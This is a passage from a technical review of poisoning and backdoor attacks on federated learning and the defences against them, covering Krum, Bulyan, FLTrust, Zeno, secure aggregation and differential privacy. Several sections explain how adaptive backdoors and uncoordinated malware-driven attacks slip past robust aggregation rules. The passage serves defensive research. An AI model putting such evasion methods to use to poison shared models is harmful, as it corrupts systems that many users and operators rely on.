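| Attack | Krum: accuracy | Krum: backdoor success | Multi-Krum: accuracy | Multi-Krum: backdoor success |
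|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaling | 84.0% | 7.91% | 94.4% | 5.35% |
| Constrain-and-scale | 71.3% | 75.99% | 93.0% | 99.54% |
| Attack fitted to Krum | 91.8% | 100% | 93.1% | 99.74% |

Krum selected a poisoned update in 29 of the 100 rounds. Picking one of the ten updates at random would have done so in about 30, so Krum offered practically no protection. One malicious client per round was enough for the backdoor to succeed 98.2% of the time under Krum and 99.2% under Multi-Krum. The success rate was also above 98% on MNIST and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

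Constrain-and-scale, published in 2018, did almost as well as the new method against Multi-Krum, so the comparison with simple scaling makes the new method look more important than it is. Against Krum, the part of the method that imitates Krum's score raised average backdoor success over the 100 rounds only from 86.2% to 88.1%. It mainly kept the model's ordinary accuracy from collapsing in some rounds. Subramanian and colleagues expect the attack to weaken if the attackers' data are unlike those of other clients, or if honest updates lie very close together.

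### Attackers who know little or work alone

In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) show that a lone attacker can learn which updates a server accepts without knowing the rule it uses to select them. After each round, the malicious client tests the new public model for signs of its backdoor. It makes its next update more like the public model if it finds few signs, and gives more weight to the backdoor if it finds many.

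One of ten clients was malicious in these tests, and all ten took part in every round. The table compares backdoor success for an ordinary backdoor and for the adaptive version:

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0.0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |

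A defence can thus stop nearly every ordinary backdoor and still fail against a client that adapts. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary backdoor succeeded 50.6% of the time against plain averaging, and the adaptive backdoor succeeded more often than that against each of these three rules. The result depends on how the attacker measures closeness to the public model. With cosine similarity, the adaptive backdoor succeeded less than 4% of the time against each rule on CIFAR-10. The honest clients also had similar data, and a client that the server samples only occasionally would learn more slowly.

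*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers many attackers who never communicate. Controlling 20% of a million phones means controlling 200,000 devices, and a central server that coordinates them might be discovered. Malware could instead run separately on each phone, using only that phone's data and the models it receives. The malware estimates how large a change the federated learning server will accept by measuring the distances between successive public models, which reflect the size of the updates accepted so far.

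As the paper defines the more damaging version of the attack, each malicious client trains honestly and then moves the resulting model towards zero. The clients push in nearly the same direction without any coordination, because they all start from the same public model. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this cost when 20% of clients were malicious:

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
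|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 28.4 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 53.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 |

The definition suggests that FLAME did so badly because it clusters models by cosine distance, which does not change when a model is shrunk towards zero. Euclidean distance does change, which may have helped Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum when the server has no clean data of its own and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. Multi-Krum still lost 22 points on CIFAR-10, and it lost slightly more under ALIE than under the new attack.

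### How far newer checks help

ALIE and the adaptive backdoor both got past Bulyan without exceeding the number of attackers it is meant to tolerate. When the attackers submit identical values near the median, Bulyan's second filter keeps those values and discards honest clients' values that lie farther away.

Divide-and-Conquer is better at detecting attackers who all push the same way, because it finds the direction in which updates differ most. In the million-parameter example with 20 attackers among 100 clients, each poisoned update is as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to one another. But along the attackers' direction, the updates split into two groups a distance of 1 apart, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16. The honest differences have a total variance of about 1, spread over roughly 100 directions, and contribute only about 0.01 to each, so the attack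 stands out clearly. To hide it, the attackers would have to reduce their shift to about a quarter of its length.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the largest loss of accuracy fell from 36.8 points with earlier defences to 6.1 with Divide-and-Conquer for one network, and from 32.5 to 6.3 for another. On shopping records, it fell from 11.6 points to 1.8. In every case, the largest loss with Divide-and-Conquer came from an attack designed specifically against it.

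The proof for Divide-and-Conquer assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, as they did in those tests. When their data differ, honest updates can also vary strongly in one direction and hide the attackers' updates. On a heterogeneous set of handwritten characters, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim a substantial advantage over earlier defences only against attackers who couldn't see honest updates.

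Using several rounds of history can also limit how far attackers can shift their updates. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the random part of the honest spread falls to about 23% of its former size. In the million-parameter example, attackers who want to stay as close as honest clients can shift their updates by only 0.23 instead of 1. Multi-Krum's result along the honest direction becomes about 0.14 instead of −0.05, so training moves forward again. The benefit disappears if the honest spread comes mainly from lasting differences between clients' data.

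A server can also look for clients that keep pushing the model in the same direction. FoolsGold compares the sums of clients' past updates, and it worked well against PoisonedFL, whose fake clients are consistent over time. When Mouri and colleagues tested that attack, plain averaging lost 83.6 points on MNIST and 62.4 on CIFAR-10, while FoolsGold lost only 3.4 and 10.6. Against the clients that never communicate, FoolsGold's performance was unstable and depended on how many there were. It did nothing to stop McGaughey and colleagues' single attacker, whose backdoor succeeded 98.6% of the time on Fashion-MNIST.

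Defences such as SpectralKrum compare new updates with a store of past results. Each time the server accepts a poisoned update, the attackers gain some influence over that store. A slow attack that starts early may therefore make later poisoned updates look normal.

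## Whether the server can compare individual updates

A server can run Krum or FLAME only if it receives every update separately, or at least learns how far apart the updates are. Clients have good reason to withhold this information, because an update can reveal the data that produced it.

### What one update reveals

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, explain the danger with a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Common networks for this task have at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only if the client has typed that word. The nonzero entries of an update therefore reveal which words the client typed recently. The sum of many updates shows only that at least one client typed a word, not which client did. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, cite attacks that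 go further and reconstruct private training data from gradients.

### A masked sum with three clients

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but hides the individual updates. In the simplest version that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. All numbers wrap around at some limit, like the hours on a clock.

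Suppose three clients have the updates 10, 12 and 50, and numbers wrap around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the number 25, clients 1 and 3 on 36, and clients 2 and 3 on 41.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 + 25 + 36 | 71 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 − 25 + 41 | 28 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 − 36 − 41 = −27 | 73 |

The messages add up to 172, which wraps around to 72. This is the true sum, so the server can compute the average, 24.

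Krum needs the distances between updates. The real updates of clients 1 and 2 are only 2 apart, with client 3 far from both, but the closest pair of messages is 71 and 73. A better score wouldn't help, because with other random numbers, any three updates with the same sum, such as three updates of 24, would have produced exactly the same messages. The protection also covers attackers, since client 3 could replace 50 with any number and its message would still look random. *SAFELearning* (2021) makes the same point about secure aggregation in general.

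Clients can hide their updates from an averaging server while sending less than twice as much data. In the full protocol, clients exchange short seeds and expand them into masks as long as the update. If up to a third of the clients drop out, the others can help the server remove the leftover masks. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection when there are 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, and 1.98 times as much with 16,384 clients and 17 million parameters.

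### Proofs that an update is short

RoFL, built by Lycklama and colleagues, keeps the masked sum but limits the size of each hidden update. Each client sends its masked update with a commitment, which fixes the update's values without revealing them. The server can add commitments together without opening them. The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is within the limit but reveals nothing else about it. The limit can apply to each parameter or to the length of the whole update. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a type of proof whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of values it covers.

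Lycklama and colleagues tested how much such limits help, using handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, with 30 clients taking part per round, and CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, with 40 per round. A single malicious client that took part in one round could plant a backdoor by lengthening its update 30-fold for the digits or 100-fold for CIFAR-10. Limiting the length to 4 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. Suitable limits also stopped a client that attacked in every round, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

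These backdoors targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens. Limits did much less against backdoors for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest clients hold examples that would correct the model. The tests also assumed that fewer than 5% of clients in a round were malicious.

RoFL is a private form of norm clipping and does not select a majority subset. The server can check that each update's norm is within a limit, but not whether the update resembles the others. An update within the limit that points in the wrong direction therefore still enters the sum with full weight.

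### Selection on hidden updates

In principle, cryptography can carry out any selection rule without revealing the updates. Secret sharing, for instance, splits a number into random-looking pieces held by several parties, so that only a large enough group can recover it. The parties can add two hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Summing the updates takes only additions, while Krum's 4,950 distances need about 8.2 billion multiplications per round for 100 clients and the MNIST network with 1.66 million parameters.

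Krum then has to sort the distances. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that even one comparison takes a lot of computation, because the program must follow the same steps whatever the hidden values are. Any shortcut would reveal something about those values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, also takes a lot of computation. *Flamingo* (2023) rejects it even for plain sums, because encrypting and jointly decrypting such long vectors takes too much computation.

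Several systems reduce the work by revealing part of the information to the server. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In BREA, the clients compute pairwise distances on secret shares, and the server receives all the distances in the clear to finish Multi-Krum. SHARE securely sums the updates within random groups of clients, then applies a robust rule to the group averages, which the server can read. As with bucketing, one attacker can spoil a whole group.

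The distances between updates can reveal the updates themselves. In the three-client example, the distances are 2, 38 and 40 and the sum is 72, so the updates must be either 10, 12 and 50 or 38, 36 and −2. Updates range from 0 to 99, which rules out the second set, so the server can work out every update. With a million parameters, the server can't recover most of each update from the distances, but it can still tell which clients have similar data.

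Other systems reveal less but have different drawbacks. SecureDL filters updates by cosine similarity entirely on hidden values, but every participant has to communicate with every other. SEAR's privacy depends on the security of its trusted hardware.

### Giskard's hidden median

Touat and colleagues' system, Giskard, has no central server and computes a coordinate-wise median instead of selecting updates. For each parameter, it finds the median by repeatedly counting how many clients' values are at or below a given number.

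The seven numbers from before are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 and two values of −5, and the permitted range is −8 to 8. Two numbers are at or below 0, so the median is above 0. All seven are at or below 4 and also at or below 2, so the median is at most 2. Four are at or below 1, so the median is at most 1. Each further question halves the remaining interval, and the interval narrows towards the median, 1.0.

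Each client answers 1 for yes or 0 for no and splits its answer into secret shares for a small committee of participants. The committee checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine client can change a count by at most one. A tree of committees sums the answers, and the top committee adds random noise and reveals only the noisy count. Touat and colleagues rate Krum unsuitable for this scheme on all three of their criteria: how compactly committees can summarise the inputs, how efficiently they can check them, and how much secure arithmetic the rule needs.

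Giskard requires fewer than a quarter of participants to be Byzantine, and it still needs an extremely large amount of communication. When 10% are Byzantine, the busiest participant sends and receives 392 gigabytes among 1,000 participants, and 1.99 terabytes among a million, to compute the median of a single number. Touat and colleagues calculated these figures from their implementation's message sizes and did not run a network of that size. In their formula, communication is proportional to the number of parameters, so one round with the MNIST network and 1,000 participants would take about 650 million gigabytes per participant. Among a million participants, Giskard still needs up to 722 times less communication per participant than a design with a single committee.

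The rules that need the least computation to run on hidden updates may be less robust. Touat and colleagues tested accuracy without the cryptography, with 25 attackers among 100 participants. When participants' data were very different, the attack from *Fall of Empires* reduced MNIST accuracy to 18% with Giskard's median and 47% with the trimmed mean. Accuracy was 97% with CAF, a rule that repeatedly analyses the directions in which updates vary, but CAF requires too much computation for the committees. When the data were moderately different, accuracy stayed above 95% with all three rules.

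### Proofs for outside auditors

The system of Lesaignoux and colleagues selects whole updates, but the server sees all of them. The system's proofs let outside auditors check, without seeing the updates, that the server followed the rule.

1. Each client rescales its update to a standard length and sends it to the server together with the original length. It also publishes commitments to both.
2. The server checks that the rescaled updates have the right length, adds them up and computes each one's cosine similarity with the total. This takes one comparison per client instead of one per pair.
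3. It keeps the updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold and averages them at their original lengths.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs of the similarities, the selection and the average. These don't reveal which clients the server rejected, or how many.

Restoring the original lengths may let a client gain influence by enlarging an update whose direction passes the test, because the core protocol sets no tight limit on length.

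Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the time for each round's proofs on a rented cloud server:

| Parameters | Clients | Creating the proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These times assume that the server does not help a client submit a wrongly rescaled update. Removing that assumption adds about 28 minutes of checking in the largest case. The accuracy tests were much smaller, using 20 to 50 clients and three datasets. Across six attacks, the method lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum.

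Such delays might be acceptable for hospitals that train a model over weeks. But the hospitals would still have to show the server their updates, and Lesaignoux and colleagues explicitly leave secure aggregation out of scope. So neither this system nor Giskard performs majority-subset selection on updates that the server cannot see.

### Noise that hides the differences

Even with secure aggregation, the finished model can still reveal information about the training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. It requires that changing one record in the data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

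If clients don't trust the server, each must add noise to its update before sending it. Plain averaging cancels much of this noise, but a selection rule compares the updates while they still contain all of it. Attackers don't have to add noise, and the noise in honest updates spreads them further apart, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish.

The experiments of Guerraoui and colleagues show how large the noise can be. They used a network with 79,510 parameters and limited each gradient to a length of at most 2. For MNIST with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.00001 in each step, their formula gives noise with a total length of about 12 when clients use batches of 50 images. With batches of 1,000, a single image has less influence, and the length falls to about 1.7.

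The robustness condition requires the true gradient to be longer than K times the standard deviation of the honest updates, where K depends on the aggregation rule. For minimum-diameter averaging with 15 clients and three attackers, K is 0.71. With batches of 50, the gradient would have to be longer than 8.7, but its maximum length is 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With batches of 1,000, the condition can hold, but only while the gradient is longer than about 1.2.

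Guerraoui and colleagues also derived how this threshold, written τ here, depends on the settings. The condition can hold for all gradients longer than τ only if

τ² ≥ 4K²C²d × ln(1.25b/(mδ)) / (bm(e^ε − 1)),

where C is the maximum gradient length, d the number of parameters, b the batch size and m the number of training examples. Larger models and stronger privacy raise the minimum, while larger batches lower it.

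Tests with 15 clients supported this. Without attackers, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was close to 80% for most batch sizes. Under the more serious attacks, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that batches of about 50 achieved without attackers. With six attackers using ALIE and ε = 0.05, accuracy stayed below 60% even with batches of 1,500. All clients drew from one common dataset, so the results don't include the effect of heterogeneity. Real clients would also have different data, and many phones may not hold 1,000 examples.

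### What newer theory keeps

Later work has relaxed the assumptions but not removed the conflict. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that gradients have a maximum length. Clients instead shorten the difference between their current momentum and a running estimate before adding noise, and the server uses a second momentum to smooth out the noise.

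Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the squared gradient is proportional to R + R^(2/3), where

R = (√d/ε) × (1/√H + √κ) + √κ.

Here H is the number of honest clients and κ is the aggregation rule's robustness parameter. The term with 1/√H comes from privacy alone and shrinks as more honest clients join. The last term, √κ, comes from attackers alone. The remaining term, √d/ε × √κ, comes from having both, and more clients do not reduce it if the share of attackers stays the same.

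With 100 clients, ten of them attackers, κ is at least 0.125 for any rule, so √κ is at least 0.35, while 1/√H is 0.11. With 10,000 clients, 1,000 of them attackers, 1/√H falls to 0.01 but √κ is still at least 0.35. Islamov and colleagues note that their bound resembles a lower bound that Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 for problems with a single minimum, so a better proof is unlikely to remove the extra error. In their experiments on MNIST, with 20 honest clients and ε between 3 and 23, their method performed as well as or better than the two methods they compared it with.

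### Adding the noise later

Noise added after the robust step does not widen the spread of honest updates. A trusted server could select updates first and then add noise to their average, but clients would have to let it see their updates. Selection also makes the required noise harder to limit, because a change in one client's data can change which other updates the server keeps. Giskard's counts avoid this problem because one client can change each count by at most one.

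Touat and colleagues compared the two orders on handwritten characters with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine, again without running the cryptography. Under the attack from *Fall of Empires* with ε = 100, Giskard's method reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for CAF and 10% for the median when participants added noise to their own updates. Giskard's method was the most accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. However, the privacy levels were weak, because even ε = 10 allows a probability to change by a factor of about 22,000.

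## Judging updates against a trusted reference instead

A server with some clean data can compare each update with one it computes from that data, or test how each update changes the model's error. Its judgement of an update then doesn't depend on how many other clients sent something similar.

### FLTrust

The best-known defence of this kind comes from Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*. The server holds a root dataset, a small clean dataset for the same task, with 100 examples by default. Each round has four steps:

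1. The clients train as usual and send their updates. The server trains the same model on the root dataset to obtain its own update, x_0.
2. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and x_0, and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of x_0.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

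Suppose x_0 is (3, 4) and five clients send the updates from the earlier table of distances:

| Client's update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| (6, 8) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (−1, 7) | 0.71 | (−0.71, 4.95) |
| (−3, −4) | 0 | No weight |
| (30, 40) | 1 | (3, 4) |

The server obtains (2.55, 3.92), while plain averaging would give (7.2, 10.8). Both the cut at zero and the rescaling are necessary. On MNIST with unevenly divided digits, removing the cut raised the error rate from 5% to 28% even without attackers. Removing the rescaling let clients with greatly enlarged updates raise the error rate to 94%.

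Attackers can outnumber honest clients and still fail to reverse the model's progress, because every update that gets any weight points at least partly along x_0. Suppose 40 honest clients send exactly x_0 and 60 attackers try to push the model sideways. An update at right angles to x_0 gets no weight, so the attackers push furthest sideways with updates at about 54 degrees to x_0. The combined update then moves the model 0.81 of x_0's length along x_0 and 0.38 sideways. In practice, honest updates also differ from x_0, which lowers their scores and gives attackers more influence.

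In tests by Cao and colleagues, FLTrust withstood existing attacks on MNIST with up to 90% malicious clients. It tolerated roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset, when the attack was designed specifically for FLTrust.

The proof covers any number of malicious clients, but its error bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For the MNIST network, with 1.66 million parameters and 100 root examples, this factor is about 244. Reducing it to 1 would take six million examples, 100 times the size of MNIST's training set. The proof also assumes that clients and server draw data from the same distribution, so it doesn't explain the good results on uneven data.

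### Testing what an update does

A server can also apply each update to the model and measure the loss, a numerical measure of error, on clean examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give an update x_i the score

L(w) − L(w + x_i) − ρ‖x_i‖²,

where L is the loss on a few clean examples and ρ is a small constant that penalises long updates. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

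In the seven-number example, suppose the model is at 0, the clean data put the best value at 1.16, and the loss is the squared distance from that value. An update of −5 raises the loss from 1.35 to 37.9, so the server discards it. If both attackers send 0.7, each of their updates lowers the loss to 0.21, while the honest 1.7 lowers it only to 0.29. With b = 2 and a tiny ρ, the server drops the 1.7 and one 0.7 and gets 0.96, compared with 0.86 from minimum-diameter averaging.

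Zeno needs only one honest client, as long as b, the number of lowest-scoring updates it discards, is at least the number of malicious clients. The best remaining update then scores at least as high as the best honest one, the second best at least as high as the second-best honest one, and so on. But setting b too high loosens the error bound. With 20 clients, eight of them malicious, the factor multiplying the noise in the bound is 0.08 for b = 8 and 144 for b = 19.

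The tests used only four clean images per round. The server draws them after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor updates to them. But the server needs new images each round, or 4,000 over 1,000 rounds. When clients hold different data, the convergence proof assumes that the server has access to the entire dataset. That assumption may suit a company that distributes computing work, but it doesn't suit federated learning.

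*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing b. The server computes the loss of every client's model on clean data, splits the losses into two clusters and averages the models in the lower one. This method also requires only one honest client. With five of ten clients malicious and similar data on every client, accuracy on MNIST stayed above 98% under all three attacks tested. Multi-Krum's accuracy fell to 50% when attackers changed labels, though its theory doesn't cover five attackers among ten clients.

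The server in these tests had a lot of clean data. On CIFAR-10, it checked models on 5,000 images from the test set, as many as each client had for training. The attackers also acted independently. If they cooperated, one could send a model with a loss of 1,000, which would make the clustering put losses of 0.5 and 2 in the same group.

Loss checks may also miss backdoors, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger.

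### Using clean data more sparingly

*H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares each client's update with a reference on small random segments of the parameters instead of all of them. If a parameter has the value a in the reference and b in the client's update, their similarity is |a| / (|b − a| + |a|). This is 1 when the values are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The server averages the similarities over a segment, subtracts a penalty for unusual length and lists the clients with the highest scores. It repeats this with other segments and averages only the updates from clients that were on every list.

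The reference can come from clean data on the server or from at least one client known to be honest. With such a reference, H+ is meant for cases where half or more of the clients are malicious. If the server has neither, it uses the output of a rule such as Krum as the reference, and attackers must be a minority. With 20% of clients sending random noise, adding H+ to Krum in this way raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 30% to 55%. Much of the gain may come from averaging several updates, since Krum keeps only one.

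A method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 uses clean data only for the directions in which clients disagree most. Statisticians call the underlying problem semi-verified mean estimation: finding an average from many untrusted measurements and a few trusted ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, solve it in three steps:

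1. The server finds the p directions in which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance in all p directions is above a threshold, it removes some clients at random, favouring those that lie far out along these directions. It repeats this until at least one of the p variances is below the threshold.
3. For the p directions, it uses the update computed from clean data. For everything else, it uses the average of the remaining clients.

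Suppose four honest clients send (1, 1), six attackers send (−5, 1), and the clean data give (0.7, 1.6). The clients disagree only about the first parameter. With p = 1, the server therefore takes the first parameter from the clean data and the second from the clients, giving (0.7, 1). This is closer to (1, 1) than either the clean data's update or the plain average of the clients' updates, (−2.6, 1).

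Liu and colleagues prove that the error need not grow with the number of parameters, and that no method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor. The proof requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to d/α, where d is the number of parameters and α is the honest share of clients. In their MNIST test, 400 of 500 clients were malicious and the server had 50 clean images. The method generally did better than Zeno. However, the network had about 25,000 parameters, so d/α was about 127,000, far more than the 500 clients. The test also used p = 5, while the proof requires more than 40. The proof therefore doesn't cover the good results, which were only against random noise and reversed updates.

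| Method | Malicious clients tolerated | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | About 40% to 60% in tests against adaptive attacks | 100 examples |
| Zeno | All but one in theory | Four fresh examples per round in tests |
| Loss-based clustering | All but one in theory, half in tests | 4,000 to 5,000 examples in tests |
| H+ | Half or more with a trusted reference, otherwise under half | Clean data on the server, or one known honest client |
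| Semi-verified estimation | Any share below 100% in theory, 80% in tests | 50 examples in tests |

All five still need access to individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation just as Krum does.

### The case that judging is as hard as learning

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that neither a majority nor clean data can provide robustness without giving up the benefits of collaboration. Their argument has five parts:

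1. Nearly all robust rules score an update by its distance from a reference or by its behaviour on test data, and accept it if the score is good enough. They count Krum, norm limits and FLTrust as distance-based, and Zeno as behaviour-based.
2. A distance rule that never made a mistake would need a reference and a threshold that separate every good update from every bad one. Anyone who knew these could find good updates by searching near the reference, and could therefore train the model alone.
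3. A distance rule used by someone who still has something to learn must therefore accept some harmful updates. If it allows changes of length δ per round, attackers can move the model by up to δτ in τ rounds. Lowering δ slows honest clients as well.
4. A behaviour rule can test updates only on the data that the evaluator has. Its verdicts are reliable only if those data represent the whole task.
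5. If they do, a model trained on those data alone would be nearly as good as possible, so the evaluator would gain little from the others.

The distance rules tested were Multi-Krum, a norm limit and self-centred clipping, in which each client limits how far others' updates may lie from its own. Two of the 20 participants tried to set all the MNIST model's parameters to zero. When participants held very different data, they learned nothing under any of the rules, yet the model still moved towards the attackers' target. When their data were similar, participants learned while the attackers made slow progress.

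Changing the limit in self-centred clipping showed the conflict most clearly. With δ = 0.5, the attackers barely moved the model in 50 passes over the data, but honest participants learned nothing even without an attack. With δ = 5, honest participants learned quickly, but the attackers took almost full control within 50 passes.

In a medical test with two attackers among ten participants, the final models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Because most patients in the test data did not have diabetes, the models' error rate was 32%, the same as the best result in the study that Raynal and Troncoso were reproducing. Nobody could have told from average accuracy alone that the models never detected the disease.

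In a test of behaviour rules, one of ten participants received increasing shares of the MNIST data, and its verdicts were checked against the full dataset. With a random 10% of the training data, it accepted 32% of harmful updates under one rule and 37% under another. Its verdicts improved as it received more data, but it also had less to gain from learning from others. The results were similar when the server did the testing.

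### Which premises hold up

The third step is well supported for distance rules, since attacks such as ALIE cause damage through small shifts that those rules accept. The behaviour half is strongest when the evaluator's data contain no examples of some kind of case. For example, a server with no pictures of sevens cannot teach a model to recognise them, and it also cannot detect that an update has ruined this ability.

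The argument is weaker when the evaluator has a little data of every kind, because measuring a model's accuracy takes much less data than training the model. If a model is 90% accurate, 100 random test images measure its accuracy with a typical error of 3 percentage points, and 1,000 images with an error of about 1 point, however many parameters the model has. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, a model trained only on the 100 root examples had an error rate of 21%, while FLTrust, which used the same examples to judge updates, had an error rate of 5%.

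The proof doesn't distinguish between judging updates and learning a model. It assumes that the test data give a good estimate of the loss for every possible model at once. Data that meet this condition are enough for both tasks, but a server that only has to judge 100 submitted updates doesn't need to meet it. The server does need to keep the test examples secret or draw new ones, as Zeno does, because attackers could otherwise tailor their updates to those examples.

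The experiment on behaviour rules also may make these rules look worse than they are. All ten participants were honest, and an update counted as harmful if its score on the full dataset was even slightly on the wrong side of the limit. Accepting an update that misses the limit so narrowly does little damage. The second step likewise applies only to rules that never make mistakes, and it ignores how hard it is to search for good updates among millions of parameters.

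Theory for trusted references partly supports Raynal and Troncoso. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) weight clients by how well their updates align with a trusted gradient. They assume that the squared error of this gradient is at most η_0 + η_1‖g‖², where g is the true gradient and η_1 is below 1. If clients send their gradients uncompressed, the bound on the average of ‖g‖² includes the term 2η_0/(1 − η_1), which neither more rounds nor more honest clients can remove. But if the server trained on its own data until the trusted gradient was zero, the same assumption would limit ‖g‖² to η_0/(1 − η_1), half that term, so the theorem gives no reason to involve the clients.

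Semi-verified estimation is a counterexample, at least in theory. With 50 clean images and 25,000 parameters, the error of the server's own gradient can be about 23 times the noise level in a single direction. If there are enough clients, the error bound for the combined method is about half that noise level, ignoring constants, even when 80% of clients are attackers. The argument doesn't apply because the method uses the clean data to settle a few disputed directions, not to accept or reject whole updates. Settling those directions takes far less data than learning the model.

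A large shared test set would make judgements of updates more reliable, but it would also weaken the case for federated learning. If clients supply the examples, they give up some privacy, and if the examples are public, the server can train on them. The remaining benefit of federated learning then depends on what the clients' data add, which is often knowledge of rare cases. Even a large test set covers these badly. If one image in 10,000 shows a rare disease, a test set of 5,000 images contains on average half an example of it.

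### Small and biased root datasets

Defenders of root datasets answer that a small one is cheap to make. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had employees type with Gboard to create such data, and that a company can pay people to label a hundred digits. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) adds that a provider who trains a model on clean data before clients fine-tune it can keep some of that data. In the paper's system, the server kept 1,000 images.

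*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses only 0.01% of the data as its reference, or about seven images for MNIST. The server sends these images to every client, which trains on them along with its own data. The server then checks how confidently each returned model classifies the images, and a classifier trained on simulated honest and malicious clients decides which models to keep. When 90% of 30 clients were malicious and the clients' data differed greatly, accuracy on MNIST was 92.9%, compared with 27.4% for FLTrust with an equally small root dataset. However, the simulated malicious clients used known types of attack, and every client knows the test images. An attacker could train properly on those images and poison the rest of its data, which the paper did not test.

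A biased root dataset is harder to fix than a small one. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that needing a clean root dataset limits practical use, and that one supplied by an outside auditor may still not resemble the clients' data. *FoggyTrust* (2026) warns that FLTrust may then give honest clients low trust scores. In the earlier example, six honest clients send (1, 0) and four send (0, 1). If the root dataset resembles only the larger group's data, x_0 is (1, 0) and the other four clients get a trust score of zero. If it covers both groups in proportion, x_0 is (0.6, 0.4) and the server obtains about (0.50, 0.22), so the smaller group keeps some influence, but less than its share.

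Cao and colleagues measured how much bias FLTrust tolerates by drawing too many root examples from one class. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, where an unbiased set has 10% from each class:

| Share from one class | No attack | Attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate bias did little harm. At 60% bias, FLTrust still performed well without an attack but failed under one, so an operator who tested it only with honest clients would miss the problem.

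Newer rules may tolerate more bias in the root dataset. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) criticises FLTrust for discarding every update with a negative similarity, because such updates may contain useful information. Its method, BR-DRAG, outperformed FLTrust even when BR-DRAG's root dataset was missing three classes and FLTrust's was unbiased. BR-DRAG with 5% of its root data corrupted matched FLTrust with clean data. But these tests used CIFAR-100, so 97 of the 100 classes were still present, and the root datasets had thousands of images rather than a hundred.

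## What comparative tests of these defences show

Papers that propose a defence usually test it against a few attacks. Broader comparisons cover many attacks and many defences in the same setting. Their results still depend on an assumed share of malicious clients, and researchers disagree about what share is realistic.

### How many attackers to expect

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that research had overstated the danger to production systems. Such systems can have millions of clients, and taking over each phone costs money, so an attacker can afford to control only a tiny share of the clients. They concluded that, under these conditions, simple defences that need little computation make federated learning highly robust.

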